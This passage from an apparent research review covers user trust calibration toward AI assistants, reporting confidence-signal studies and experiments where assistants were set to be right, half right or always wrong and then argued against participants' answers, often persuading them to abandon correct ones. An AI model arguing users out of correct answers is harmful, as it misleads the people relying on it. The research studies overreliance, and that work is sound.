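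| Kapoor and colleagues | Percentage | Trained to match, or random | Agreement followed the trained scores; correct decisions hardly changed |
| Sun and colleagues | Model's stated percentage | Too high, but higher for right answers | Correct decisions hardly changed; confidence in own answers rose |

In the trivia game, people could succeed by rejecting a wrong answer without supplying the right one. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, people had to choose among four options, so doubting an answer helped only those who could find a better one. The same confidence signal might therefore improve people's decisions about which answers to accept without improving their accuracy.

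This explanation doesn't work for the yes-or-no questions, where anyone who correctly rejects the model's answer has the right one. Better information could therefore have made participants more accurate. But the stated confidence was nearly always 80% or more, so people who took it at face value would have accepted almost every answer. Lower, better calibrated numbers might have produced a different result.

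None of the four trials asked people to estimate the probability that the model's answer was right, so their results can't be converted into a calibration gap or compared directly with the simulated reduction. The experiment with stated confidence comes closest, but it measured people's confidence in their own final answers, which often differed from the model's.

### Learning from feedback

Users could also learn how reliable a model is by finding out when it was wrong. The experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people came to prefer accurate assistants only with feedback, also measured how much people learned this way. Each participant answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer,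 and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

The first two experiments used GPT-4.5 as the assistant. Their fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment instead used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer.

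| Feedback and final question | Switched after an assistant that was always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, unsure of answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback, unsure of answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Feedback, sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| No feedback, sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the always-wrong assistant less, but still more than its record justified. On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can choose the other option. Someone who had learned from the first four conversations that the assistant was always wrong would never have switched to its answer, but 61% did when they were unsure.

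Some of them might have switched anyway. The researchers estimated the chance of this as $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the participant's confidence in the original answer, from 0 (entirely unsure) to 1 (certain). The estimate was about 40% for the unsure participants, so the assistant still influenced them. It was only about 3% for the sure participants, but the 21% who switched were not significantly more than this by the researchers' test. This is weak evidence that the assistant no longer influenced them, because the group had only about 50 people.

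People's opinions of the assistant changed more than their behaviour. With feedback, participants who had been unsure rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7 when it had always been wrong, and 3.0 when it had always been right. Those whose assistant was always wrong evidently knew it was unreliable, but most still sided with it. A survey that asked only whether people trusted the assistant would not have shown this.

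A fourth experiment, with GPT-5, suggests that some of this reliance may have been reasonable. The researchers chose questions so that participants' own first answers were right in two of the first four conversations, and feedback told participants so. When the assistant had also been right in two of the four, participants went on to switch 55% of the time, even though they had been about 90% confident in their own answers. Because the two records were equal, it was reasonable for participants to give the assistant's opinion about the same weight as their own.

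Feedback had much the same effect when the assistant sent only a one-line hint with no arguments. Among participants who were sure of their answer, 25% switched when earlier hints had always been right and 6% when they had always been wrong. Hints were less persuasive than conversations overall, but the track record's effect on switching was not significantly smaller. People may therefore have been learning how far to trust a cue, rather than building a relationship with the assistant. If so, they could perhaps also learn how far to trust a hedge or a confidence score, which would fit with Kapoor and colleagues' participants ignoring random scores.

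However, learning how reliable an assistant is overall doesn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a wrong answer, 67% of participants who were sure of their correct answer gave it up if they had received feedback, compared with 38% if they had not. The feedback had accurately taught them that the assistant was reliable, which made its one mistake more persuasive. Feedback on a track record can therefore improve calibration without changing discrimination.

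To improve discrimination, users would have to learn how much a hedge lowers the chance that an answer is right, which takes more evidence. Suppose hedged answers are right 50% of the time and unhedged ones 75%. After feedback on five answers of each kind, about 30% of users would see the hedged answers do at least as well as the unhedged ones.
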